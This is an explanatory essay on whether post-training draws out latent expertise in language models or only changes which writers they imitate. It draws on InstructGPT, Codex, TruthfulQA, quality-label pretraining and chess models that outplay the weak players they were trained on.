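# Does post-training draw out hidden expertise in language models, or only shift whom they imitate?

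## What base models imitate and what post-training might change

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by ordinary people. Post-training is all the training after that, meant to make the model useful as an assistant.

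Some researchers think pre-training teaches a model to imitate typical writers, and post-training only changes which kind of writer it imitates. Others think a pre-trained model is already much more competent than the typical writer, and that later training or a good prompt can draw this competence out. The disagreement matters most when people train a model on tasks they do badly themselves. A model that imitates its trainers would inherit their limits, but if it already has the expertise, a little training from them might be enough to draw it out.

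### From predictor to assistant

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a distribution over the next token given the tokens before it. Pre-training adjusts the network's internal numbers to give more probability to the token that came next in the training text. Developers track progress by the loss, the average negative logarithm of that probability on text outside the training set. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and lower is better for both.

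A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained, and it continues documents. If the prompt contains a question, the model may answer it, or it may write another question if the text looks like an exam paper. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls that a GPT model from early 2022 mishandled a simple request to write a poem about trees.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired labellers wrote good answers to customers' prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, continues the base model's prediction training on a small, chosen set of examples. Labellers then ranked several of the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict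 which output a labeller would prefer. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Here the scores came from the reward model, which was trained on human rankings, so the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In newer systems the score often comes from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. The supervisor is whoever or whatever supplies the examples, labels or ratings.

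Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But preference is only a rough measure of competence, and people have interpreted the result in more than one way.

### What the later stage might do

The best-known statement of the average-persona view is a November 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, Karpathy wrote that someone who asks a chatbot how to run a government is really asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". A chatbot asked for the top ten sights in Amsterdam gives an answer patterned on what labellers wrote for similar requests. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* reports Karpathy's concessions that companies hire physicians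 to answer medical questions and mathematicians to answer mathematical ones, and that a chatbot's answers typically beat those of average internet users. On this view, a chatbot can be good, but the level of its answers follows the level of the people it imitates.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes a "classic view" in which a base model trained on conflicting statements tends to repeat the most frequent one, whether or not it is true.

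OpenAI gave an early statement of the latent-expertise view in its InstructGPT announcement, suggesting that post-training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that post-training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training, too little to teach much. This is suggestive at best, since a small amount of training on the right material can teach something new, and the figure describes the practice of 2022. The view still has supporters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the varied methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

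Post-training might also give a model abilities that it could not in practice have shown before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls this capability creation. Elicitation makes the model do more often something the base model could already do. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in principle it could write nearly anything. The paper therefore judges what a model can do by its "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. A solution with a probability of one in a thousand is unlikely to appear in a single answer but very likely to appear among several thousand, so making it common is elicitation, even if the test score rises sharply. Other solutions require a chain of improbable intermediate steps that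 ordinary sampling does not complete.

Under this definition, the name of the training method doesn't determine whether training created an ability or drew it out. Fine-tuning can give a model new behaviour if the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only amplify existing behaviour. Li and Liu accept a drawback of the definition, which is that the boundary between creating an ability and drawing it out moves with the budget. A claim that training created an ability therefore means little without an account of how hard anyone looked for it beforehand.

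### Can a predictor of people exceed people?

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might only be able to match human performance. Sutskever disagreed. He said you could ask a good enough network what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Such a person may not exist, but he thought the network would have a decent chance of extrapolating how they would behave. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that predicting people's words well enough requires understanding the thoughts and feelings that produce them, and that a network could use this understanding to work out what someone with a new combination of traits would do. He expected this to work to a fair degree, though not indefinitely.

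The weak point is the assumption that a network will extrapolate to text better than any it was trained on. Pre-training rewards it only for matching the training text, so whether it extrapolates has to be tested by experiment. People often have in mind an anecdote that Astral Codex Ten retells from the pseudonymous writer janus. A user got a dumb answer from a GPT model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer, and got a smart one. If the story is accurate, the model was capable of a better answer than its first, but this gives no reason to think the second was beyond what some person in the data could have written.

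Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, gave a different argument against the supposed ceiling in the same year, which was that predicting text is harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone writing a line can pick two primes and multiply them, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring the product. Scientists writing the results section of a paper report what happened in their experiment, whereas a model predicting that section has to foresee it. A writer may spend days on an essay, while the network gets a fixed number of computing steps per token. People also make mistakes without effort, but a good predictor must know them well enough to tell which mistake is coming, much as an actress can play an error-prone character without being error-prone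 herself.

Several of those who replied accepted that human intelligence sets no ceiling on the task but doubted how much follows from that. One objected that what perfect performance would require is a poor guide to what a network of bounded size will learn. Another compared the task to rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent's move is visible in advance but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything clever. A further question was where a model's ability comes from. A model may do its most useful thinking in order to predict people, or it may get its results by predicting people who think step by step, in which case its conclusions are right for the same reasons as theirs. A defender of the argument replied that it was only meant to show that the training pressure continues past the human level.

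That modest reading holds up against the objections, and the pressure is still having effects. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. But better prediction doesn't necessarily mean better answers, because a model that perfectly predicted a forum full of mistaken people would reproduce their mistakes.

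### The base model as a mixture of writers

A short formula separates what a model can predict from what it is likely to say. Let x be the prompt, y the answer and z the kind of writer. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

The weight p(z|x) is the probability, given the prompt, that the writer is of kind z. The other factor is the probability that this writer would give answer y. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) decomposes a model in this way, for example into the sources of its training text, and shows that a prompt changes the weights, possibly by a lot. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, uses the same sum, with one component for each author's writing style.

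This is nearly trivial as algebra, since any distribution can be split into components in many ways. It becomes informative if networks keep track of who is writing. Andreas tested this by training a small network on 10,000 short articles by three types of invented author: A-types, who believe one set of propositions; B-types, who believe another; and O-types, who believe everything in both, including the contradictions. The articles had no labels for who wrote them. Halfway through an article, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity) could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Andreas cautions that real models do not infer who is writing so cleanly.

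Given the mixture, there are three ways to get more right answers out of a model:

- Change the weights p(z|x), with a prompt that suggests an expert or with fine-tuning on experts' answers.
- Leave the weights alone and favour the most probable answer. Temperature, a sampling setting, controls this: near zero, the model gives its most probable answer instead of a random draw.
- Change p(y|x, z), so that some writer z can do what that writer could not do before.

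On the average-persona view, post-training changes little except how much weight a model gives each writer it can imitate. On the rival view, this is also true, but some of those writers are far better than the typical one. Capability creation means changing what a writer can do.

Joshi and colleagues have evidence that a little training can greatly change which kind of writer a model imitates. They took Alpaca, a small model that already had some instruction training, and fine-tuned it on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. On unrelated questions outside the training set, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Because facts about blood types don't teach a model about the climate, they infer that training switched the model to a truthful persona, that is, a kind of writer whose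 text it could already produce. As a control, they fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary trivia, which did not help. The result is less secure outside TruthfulQA. Many of the test's questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often right, and on a second set of misconceptions human judges found a rise only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has five possible answers. Nine in ten writers are typical and answer correctly 40% of the time, with their errors spread evenly at 15% on each wrong answer. The tenth is an expert who is right 90% of the time, with 2.5% on each wrong answer. A base model that has learned these habits exactly and draws its answer at random will be right 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 45% of the time. If the prompt makes clear that an expert is writing, the model will be right 90% of the time. If it instead always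 gives its most probable answer, it will be right every time, which is more reliable than any writer in the data, because the right answer has a probability of 45% and each wrong one only 13.75%. This happens because the writers' scattered errors cancel out, an effect that researchers have analysed in a general proof about averaging experts and tested with a model trained on chess games.

Now suppose the typical writers share a misconception. They are right 30% of the time, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and divide the remaining 10% among the other three answers. The experts answer as before.

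| | Right answer | Leading wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors: typical writers | 40% | 15% |
| Scattered errors: whole mixture | 45% | 13.75% |
| Shared misconception: typical writers | 30% | 60% |
| Shared misconception: whole mixture | 36% | 54.25% |
| Experts, in both cases | 90% | 2.5% |

The most probable answer is now the misconception, so a model at temperature zero gives it every time. Conditioning on experts still yields the right answer 90% of the time, and even partial conditioning can be enough. Once the experts' weight passes about 26%, the right answer becomes more probable than the misconception, and low temperature helps again. A cue in the prompt that is slightly more than three times as common in experts' text as in typical text would raise the weight from 10% to that level.

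Reinforcement learning works on the answers directly. Developers usually penalise the model for straying from its starting point, so training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the base model's. Li and Liu show that the optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(R/β), where R is its reward, and rescales. For the right answer to overtake the misconception, its reward must be higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities, 54.25/36, or about 0.41β. An answer that started at one in a million would need an advantage of more than 13β, and training would hardly ever sample it, so it would hardly ever be rewarded. A reward can therefore promote the right answer without an expert for the model to imitate, provided that whoever assigns the reward can tell which answer is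 right, since raters who share the misconception would entrench it.

### Where the views make different predictions

In the example, signalling an expert writer at least doubles accuracy, but only because the example assumes that the model has learned what experts answer as well as how they sound. The latent-expertise view predicts a real gain. If base models have mainly learned the tone, an expert prompt will produce the typical writer's errors in more confident prose, which is closer to what the average-persona view predicts.

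Changing how much weight a model gives each writer in its data cannot make it more accurate than the best one, since no weighted average of 40% and 90% exceeds 90%. Taking the most probable answer can, as long as the writers' errors are spread across different wrong answers. Extrapolation of the kind Sutskever describes could also do it, as could training that changes what an imitated writer is able to do. A strict average-persona view allows only the gain from taking the most probable answer, where errors cancel out.

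The leading companies are now debating how much post-training must add. Responding to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights two OpenAI models from the same exchange, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly equal pre-training losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain due to reinforcement learning. For open-weight models, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability at a given base-model perplexity has risen about half as fast as the frontier of such models, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. A great deal of recent progress therefore came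 from outside pre-training. This is evidence against the view that post-training adds little, but it does not show that post-training created the abilities. The figures would be the same if post-training had only made reliable what the base model managed once in a hundred tries. Telling the difference requires comparing the trained model with many samples from its own base model.

For supervision, the most important question is whether a model copies a weak supervisor's errors. If the typical writers of the second case supply the labels, a model that fits them exactly learns the misconception. But if the labels serve mainly as a sign that someone wants a correct answer, the model may do better than the people who wrote them. Much will depend on the kind of error, because a model can learn a shared misconception as a pattern, but not random slips. The false answers that Joshi and colleagues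 used were wrong every time, and they made the model less accurate even on unrelated questions. That result may not carry over to labels from people who try to be right and sometimes fail.

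## Base models that match the quality of their prompt

Two experiments from 2021 made the average-persona view much more persuasive. In one, a model wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained bugs. In the other, larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones.

### Bugs in the prompt, bugs in the answer

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested Codex, a family of models that OpenAI had trained to predict public code from GitHub. The main test was HumanEval, in which each problem describes a short function and the model has to write one that passes a set of checks. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each (pass@1). With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 72.3% at least once (pass@100). So the model could write many correct programs that it did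 not usually write.

To test whether the quality of the prompt mattered, the team took 30 of the problems and wrote a solution to each with one subtle bug. They chose common programming mistakes, such as counting one step too few or mistyping a single character, and the faulty code often still ran. They then gave Codex 158 problems at a low temperature of 0.2 under three conditions: after three correct solutions to other problems, after three buggy ones, and with no examples.

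Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. In some runs, a comment in the prompt asked for correct code even if the previous code had bugs, which helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, though correct examples may help just by showing the format. The comparison between correct and buggy examples avoids that problem because both show the same format.

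Another possible explanation is that buggy code confuses the model because it is unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues think this played little part, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common kinds of bug. The effect of size also counts against this explanation, because a larger model should be harder to confuse.

### Why a good predictor does this

A model that predicts code well has to infer how good the programmer is. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and put a bug in 10% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 40%. If the prompt contains none of the programmer's code, a perfect predictor will put a bug in 25% of the functions it writes. Each buggy function in the prompt is four times as likely to come from a careless programmer as from a careful one, so after three of them the odds are 64 to 1 that the programmer is careless, and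 the predictor's bug rate rises to almost 40%. After three correct functions, there is about a 77% chance that the programmer is careful, and the bug rate falls to about 17%.

In the mixture formula, the examples change the weights on the kinds of writer. A model that can't tell buggy code from correct code would write bugs 25% of the time in all three conditions. As models get better at spotting bugs, their bug rates in the three conditions diverge, which fits the growing gap Chen and colleagues found. The formula would also explain why the comment asking for correct code had so little effect. Programmers who have just written three buggy functions rarely improve because of a comment, and a predictor learns that from their files.

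In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-style sentences in the prompt can push this model into a "Reddit mode". Whoever writes the prompt therefore controls which mode the model enters, whether they mean to or not.

The test also supports the latent-expertise view. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it can perform the task when given a better prompt or fine-tuned on much less data than pre-training used. By that standard, Codex was capable of better code than it wrote after buggy examples, and they classed the result as misalignment rather than incompetence. A supporter of the average-persona view can reply that the correct examples only made Codex imitate more careful programmers, and that the test did not show it writing better code than those programmers do. Both readings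 are fair, but the result rules out the simplest version of the average-persona view, in which a base model has only one level of skill, that of the average writer.

### Larger models and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models imitate people's factual errors. The researchers wrote 817 questions, on subjects from health to law, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. Models answered at temperature zero, and the researchers judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counted as true but not informative. The default prompt was a short list of ordinary trivia questions with sensible answers.

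| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, no prompt | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, conspiracy-theorist prompt | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "Professor Smith" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

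The larger GPT-3 models gave fewer true answers, partly because the smallest model's answers were often true but uninformative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly higher for the largest model than for the smallest, but the share that were informative and false rose from about 59% to 79%.

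The test was also somewhat unfair to the largest model, because Lin and colleagues removed questions that this model reliably got right from one set, leaving 437. They did not filter the other 380 questions, and larger models gave fewer true answers on those too, though the decline was smaller. The share of true answers also fell in a separate family of models that played no part in the filtering, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion.

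The best evidence that the models were repeating what people say comes from a set of control questions, which Lin and colleagues made by changing one to three words in the originals. GPT-3 wrongly gave China as the origin of fortune cookies, but it correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better on the control questions, as they do on most tests. They had more knowledge, but their answers also matched popular misconceptions more closely, like the one in the earlier worked example.

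The largest GPT-3 gave even fewer true answers when its prompt contained answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. Another prompt introduced a Professor Smith, who was told to avoid common myths and to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With that prompt, the share of true answers almost tripled, from 20.4% to 58.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from declining to answer. The share of answers both true and informative rose by only about three points, and the same model did slightly better than that with no prompt at all. If the model had learned correct answers as well as the misconceptions, this prompt didn't draw them out.

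Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models. Among the largest of these, truthfulness on a multiple-choice version of the test rose with size instead of falling. The models were InstructGPT, a model from Anthropic and DeepMind's Gopher. Anthropic had trained its model to reproduce the effect of a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, the model became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. Gopher had no such training, but DeepMind had filtered its data more heavily in favour of high-quality and scientific sources. So the decline depended on the data the models were trained on and whom they were imitating. The improvement was slow at first. Lin and colleagues calculated that on a straight-line trend, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would still score only 48%, though they expected faster progress in practice. Joshi and colleagues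 showed with Alpaca that fine-tuning aimed at truthfulness did more.

### Labelling the good text

If a model infers quality from context, developers could state the quality explicitly. Chen and colleagues suggested labelling training code as good or bad, then asking for good code when the model is used.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this on small models with 124 million parameters. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text, and they put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. They then prompted the trained models with the "good" marker. When the scorer measured offensive language, the average score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The models learned from the bad text without reproducing much of it. Labelling the data throughout pre-training also worked better than labelling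 only the last half or tenth.

However, a model that avoids insults isn't necessarily more competent. In another of their experiments, the scorer checked whether Python code followed the language's official style guide. The labelled model broke the style rules less often than an ordinary model, but it solved fewer problems on HumanEval.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used a label that costs nothing, the name of the website each document came from. They put it in front of every document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without one. A model with 1.6 billion parameters that saw 160 billion tokens this way did as well, averaged over ten tests, as an ordinary model that saw 240 billion. (One of the ten was TruthfulQA, where it scored 38.5% and an ordinary model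 with the same amount of data 35.2%. Small base models were evidently still poor at it in 2025.)

They then asked the trained model questions on school science and common sense, preceded by the name of either Fact Monster, a trivia site, or 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

| Site named in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
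| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

With at most 1,000 questions per test, differences of a point or two may be due to chance, but the 7.3-point gap on CommonsenseQA is too large for that, and the differences on all four tests go in the same direction. Even invented sites helped a little. When Gao and colleagues made up a suitable-sounding address for each of their ten tests, the average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. With the same addresses, the ordinary model's average rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%. This suggests that a reliable-sounding source is not a strong cue for every base model, and that it became one here only through training.

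When Gao and colleagues replaced each site name with a random string, the model learned just as well. It therefore needs less data because the labels show which documents come from the same site, and it does not have to associate an encyclopedia with reliability. This finding does not extend to prompting with an invented address, since a random string would carry no information about a site absent from the training data.

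### Quality labels in 2026

The largest gains in competence so far come from *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a judge model rate documents for expertise, accuracy and other qualities, then put the overall rating, from "low" to "high", as a label in front of the documents on mathematics and code. A model with 7.5 billion parameters trained this way from scratch averaged 48.7% over eight tests, against 43.1% for a model trained on the same documents without labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 50.2%, against 35.8%. The model trained without labels had the same labels available in its prompts, so the wording of the prompt can't account for the difference.

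In related runs, which started from a partly trained model, the labelled model did about as well as the ordinary one when the prompt contained no label. It gave better answers only when the label was included. This is good evidence that a model's usual answer can be worse than the best it has learned to give, although Cui and colleagues had to train the model to respond to the label.

Labels also helped less when the text was already good, adding between 0.8 and 1.7 points in fine-tuning on carefully chosen examples. For code, a higher label did not always produce better programs. Cui and colleagues suspect that their judge mistook conventional code for good code.

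In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that detailed quality scores let a model reach with 60 billion tokens the performance that otherwise took 100 billion, while a three-level rating made no difference. This need not contradict other findings on rough ratings, because they left the label blank when they tested their models. They therefore measured how fast the models learned, not what happens when a prompt asks for high quality. Their data also contained only documents that had already passed a quality filter.

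*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose hidden properties were known, and found that models trained with source labels were worse at inferring those properties from short prompts but caught up when prompts were longer. This would be expected if models ordinarily learn to infer a text's source because the training data doesn't include it.

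Developers of large models have nonetheless adopted the method. Each training example for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, began with labels for its type of content, language, subject and source. Such labels are part of the text the model reads, so enough bad text after them may outweigh them. Castillo and colleagues instead feed labels to the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. Their 3-billion-parameter model kept following its labels under hostile prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable models.

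### What a label can ask for

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, so a supervisor who can label documents by quality might get a model to imitate writers better than the supervisor. Cui and colleagues did not test this with a weak judge. Their judge was a finished model with 30 billion parameters, four times as many as the model they trained. Their trouble with code shows that when a judge makes mistakes, the "high quality" label comes to mean whatever the judge likes.

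Even a perfect judge can only identify the best text that exists. Asking for something better requires the model to extrapolate, and the clearest tests of that come from games and simulated robots. *Decision Transformer*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), describes a network trained on recordings of play, each labelled with the score it went on to achieve. The user enters a target score, and the score the network achieves usually tracks the target closely. In the Atari game Seaquest, asking for a higher score than the best recording's sometimes produced one.

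That is encouraging but not reliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a request far above the recorded scores "an extrapolation request", because nothing in training determines how the network will respond. It adds that where luck matters, asking for a high score favours gambles that occasionally succeed over choices that are good on average. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) found that in a simple maze, a network asked for an unseen score repeated the usual behaviour in its data, which was enough when the usual route happened to lead somewhere useful.

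*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a case in which the method must fail. In a two-move game, the best possible score is 2, but the recordings that begin at the start all score 1, and they include both opening moves equally often. A network prompted for a score of 2 therefore has no basis for choosing the right opening, even if other recordings show how to finish well from there. It would have to join the good part of one recording to the good part of another. A language model prompted for an answer better than any in its data may similarly have to combine what different writers knew, and the label "excellent" does not provide a way to do that.

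## Chess models that outplay the people they imitate

A model doesn't always need a label to combine what different writers know. The games on an online chess site record the choices of many thousands of players, and a model that imitates all of them can sometimes outplay every one of them. Chess is well suited to studying this because ratings measure skill and researchers can leave strong players' games out of the training data.

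In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models only on games by weak players and worked out mathematically when such models should transcend their sources. They define transcending as doing better than the best source.

### Why exact imitation is not enough

The theory has k "experts", who need not be good at anything. In the chess experiment, every player counts as one. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i gives the answer y with probability f_i(y|x). Each answer earns a reward r(x, y), and R(f) is the average reward that f earns over the test inputs. A model f̂ transcends if

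R(f̂) > max_i R(f_i)

Suppose that each training answer comes from an expert picked at random, with all experts equally likely. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data, so a perfect imitator is the average of the experts:

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y|x)

Drawing an answer from this average is the same as picking an expert at random and letting that expert answer. The expected reward on an input is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

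R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i)

According to Proposition 1 of the paper, a perfect imitator that answers at random from what it has learned never transcends, meaning it never outscores the best expert it imitates. Its score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't be larger than its largest term. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the imitator scores 60%.

The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Zhang and colleagues remark that without this assumption a "bayesian weighting" of the experts might allow transcendence, but leave the analysis to others. Real text breaks the assumption because people write more about what they know. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions and 30% of car questions correctly, and a mechanic does the reverse. On a test split equally between the subjects, each scores 60%, and so does a model that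 weights them equally. But if the doctor wrote 80% of the medical text and the mechanic 80% of the car text, a model that weights them by those shares scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% on both subjects. No weighting can beat the best writer on any single question, but the model can beat both writers on the whole test because the best writer differs between questions.

### Low temperature as a vote

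Lowering the temperature gets around Proposition 1 even when the weights are equal. At temperature τ, software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results. If one move has a probability of 40% and another 30%, the odds between them are 4 to 3 at temperature 1, about 18 to 1 at temperature 0.1, and overwhelming at 0.001. At a low enough temperature, the model gives the answer with the most support among all the experts instead of answering like one chosen at random.

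Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote. In *Transcendence*, a blog post on the same work, Zhang and Malach (2024) imagine a complete beginner playing in an auditorium full of people rated 1000, who each shout out a move. The beginner plays the move shouted loudest. Each audience member sometimes blunders, but they seldom make the same blunder at the same time, so the beginner plays better than any of them.

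The comparison with voting is slightly imprecise, because the right move can win even if no player favours it. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time, but one otherwise makes blunder A and the other makes blunder B. Each player favours a blunder, but averaging their choices gives the right move 40% and each blunder 30%.

According to Proposition 2 of the paper, a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the most probable answers score higher than the best expert. The paper gives two such cases. In one, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random from all possible answers. Even if the expert picks at random 90% of the time, in a position with 20 legal moves the best move still has a probability of 14.5% and every other move 4.5%. A model trained on this expert's moves would then play perfectly at temperature zero, even though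 the expert plays the best move only about one time in seven.

In the other case, several experts are each perfect in their own area and guess at random elsewhere. With five such experts and 20 possible answers, the model gives the right answer a probability of 24% and each wrong one 4%, so if it picks the most likely answer, it is right in all five areas. Each expert is reliably right in only one, so the model beats them all on any test that covers more than one area.

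Both proofs assume that people who don't know the answer guess completely at random. Chess players don't, since a bad move usually looks good to the person making it. Only experiments can show whether real mistakes are varied enough for the vote to work.

### Training on players rated below 1000

Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its games. They drew on about a billion games played from January to October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The average Lichess player is rated around 1500, so even the last model's training data included nobody much above average. The models, called ChessFormers, read each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next character. They were not given the rules, a view of the board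 or the players' ratings.

Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. The researchers had rated those settings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against bots on Lichess. A ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the 1000 model at about 1450. At higher temperatures, their advantage over the players in their data disappeared. The model capped at 1500 only reached about the level of its data. Even at 1450, the 1000 model should score about 93% of the available points against an opponent rated 1000.

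To see where the gain came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model played at low temperature against Stockfish's weakest setting. At every turn, they sampled 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and had Stockfish evaluate them.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Engine's best move | One of its top three | One of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
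| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature gains only about two percentage points per move on average. In most positions it made little difference, but in some it added more than five points, and a few such positions can decide a game. In one example, a black rook is pinned in front of its queen, and every move but one loses heavily. At temperature 1 the model often plays one of the losing moves, but as the temperature falls it settles on the right one.

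This comparison also rules out an effect of earlier moves, because the game record in the prompt was the same at every temperature. The difference in the table therefore comes from the choice of move. If the records had differed, a model that had played well for 20 moves might have played better only because its prompt contained a careful player's record, just as Codex wrote better code after correct examples.

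The voting explanation is incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge. After about move 15, almost every chess position is new, so there are usually no past choices from the same position to count. The network has to treat similar positions as the same, and its success depends on which positions it has learned to group together. The researchers mapped the network's internal activity and found that positions with similar prospects lie close together. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that the network pools players' choices across those positions.

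They also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the answers. This is some evidence that the mechanism also works in language, but it doesn't demonstrate transcendence there, because the experiment didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't, and they don't claim to have found new abstract reasoning. The table supports this caution. Even at the lowest temperature, the 1000 model missed the engine's best move seven times in ten. It mostly played sensible moves that weak players often find, and its advantage was that it kept finding them for a whole game.

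*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes between beating the best person overall and beating, on each question, whoever is best at that question. The ChessFormers beat the best person overall. A vote is very unlikely to beat the best player on each move in chess, because among thousands of players someone will nearly always find the best move.

### Why the gain ran out at 1500

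Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, so averaging removes the mistakes and leaves a 1500 player, but that 1500 players don't differ from 2000 players in the same way.

To test this explanation, they measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. As the explanation predicts, choices varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those up to 1300 and least among those up to 1500. But these are only three data points, and the common positions are mostly openings and endgames, while many games are decided in between. Variety is also an imperfect measure, because players may disagree in an opening when several moves are good. And where most players fall for the same trap, the vote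 picks the wrong move however much the rest disagree.

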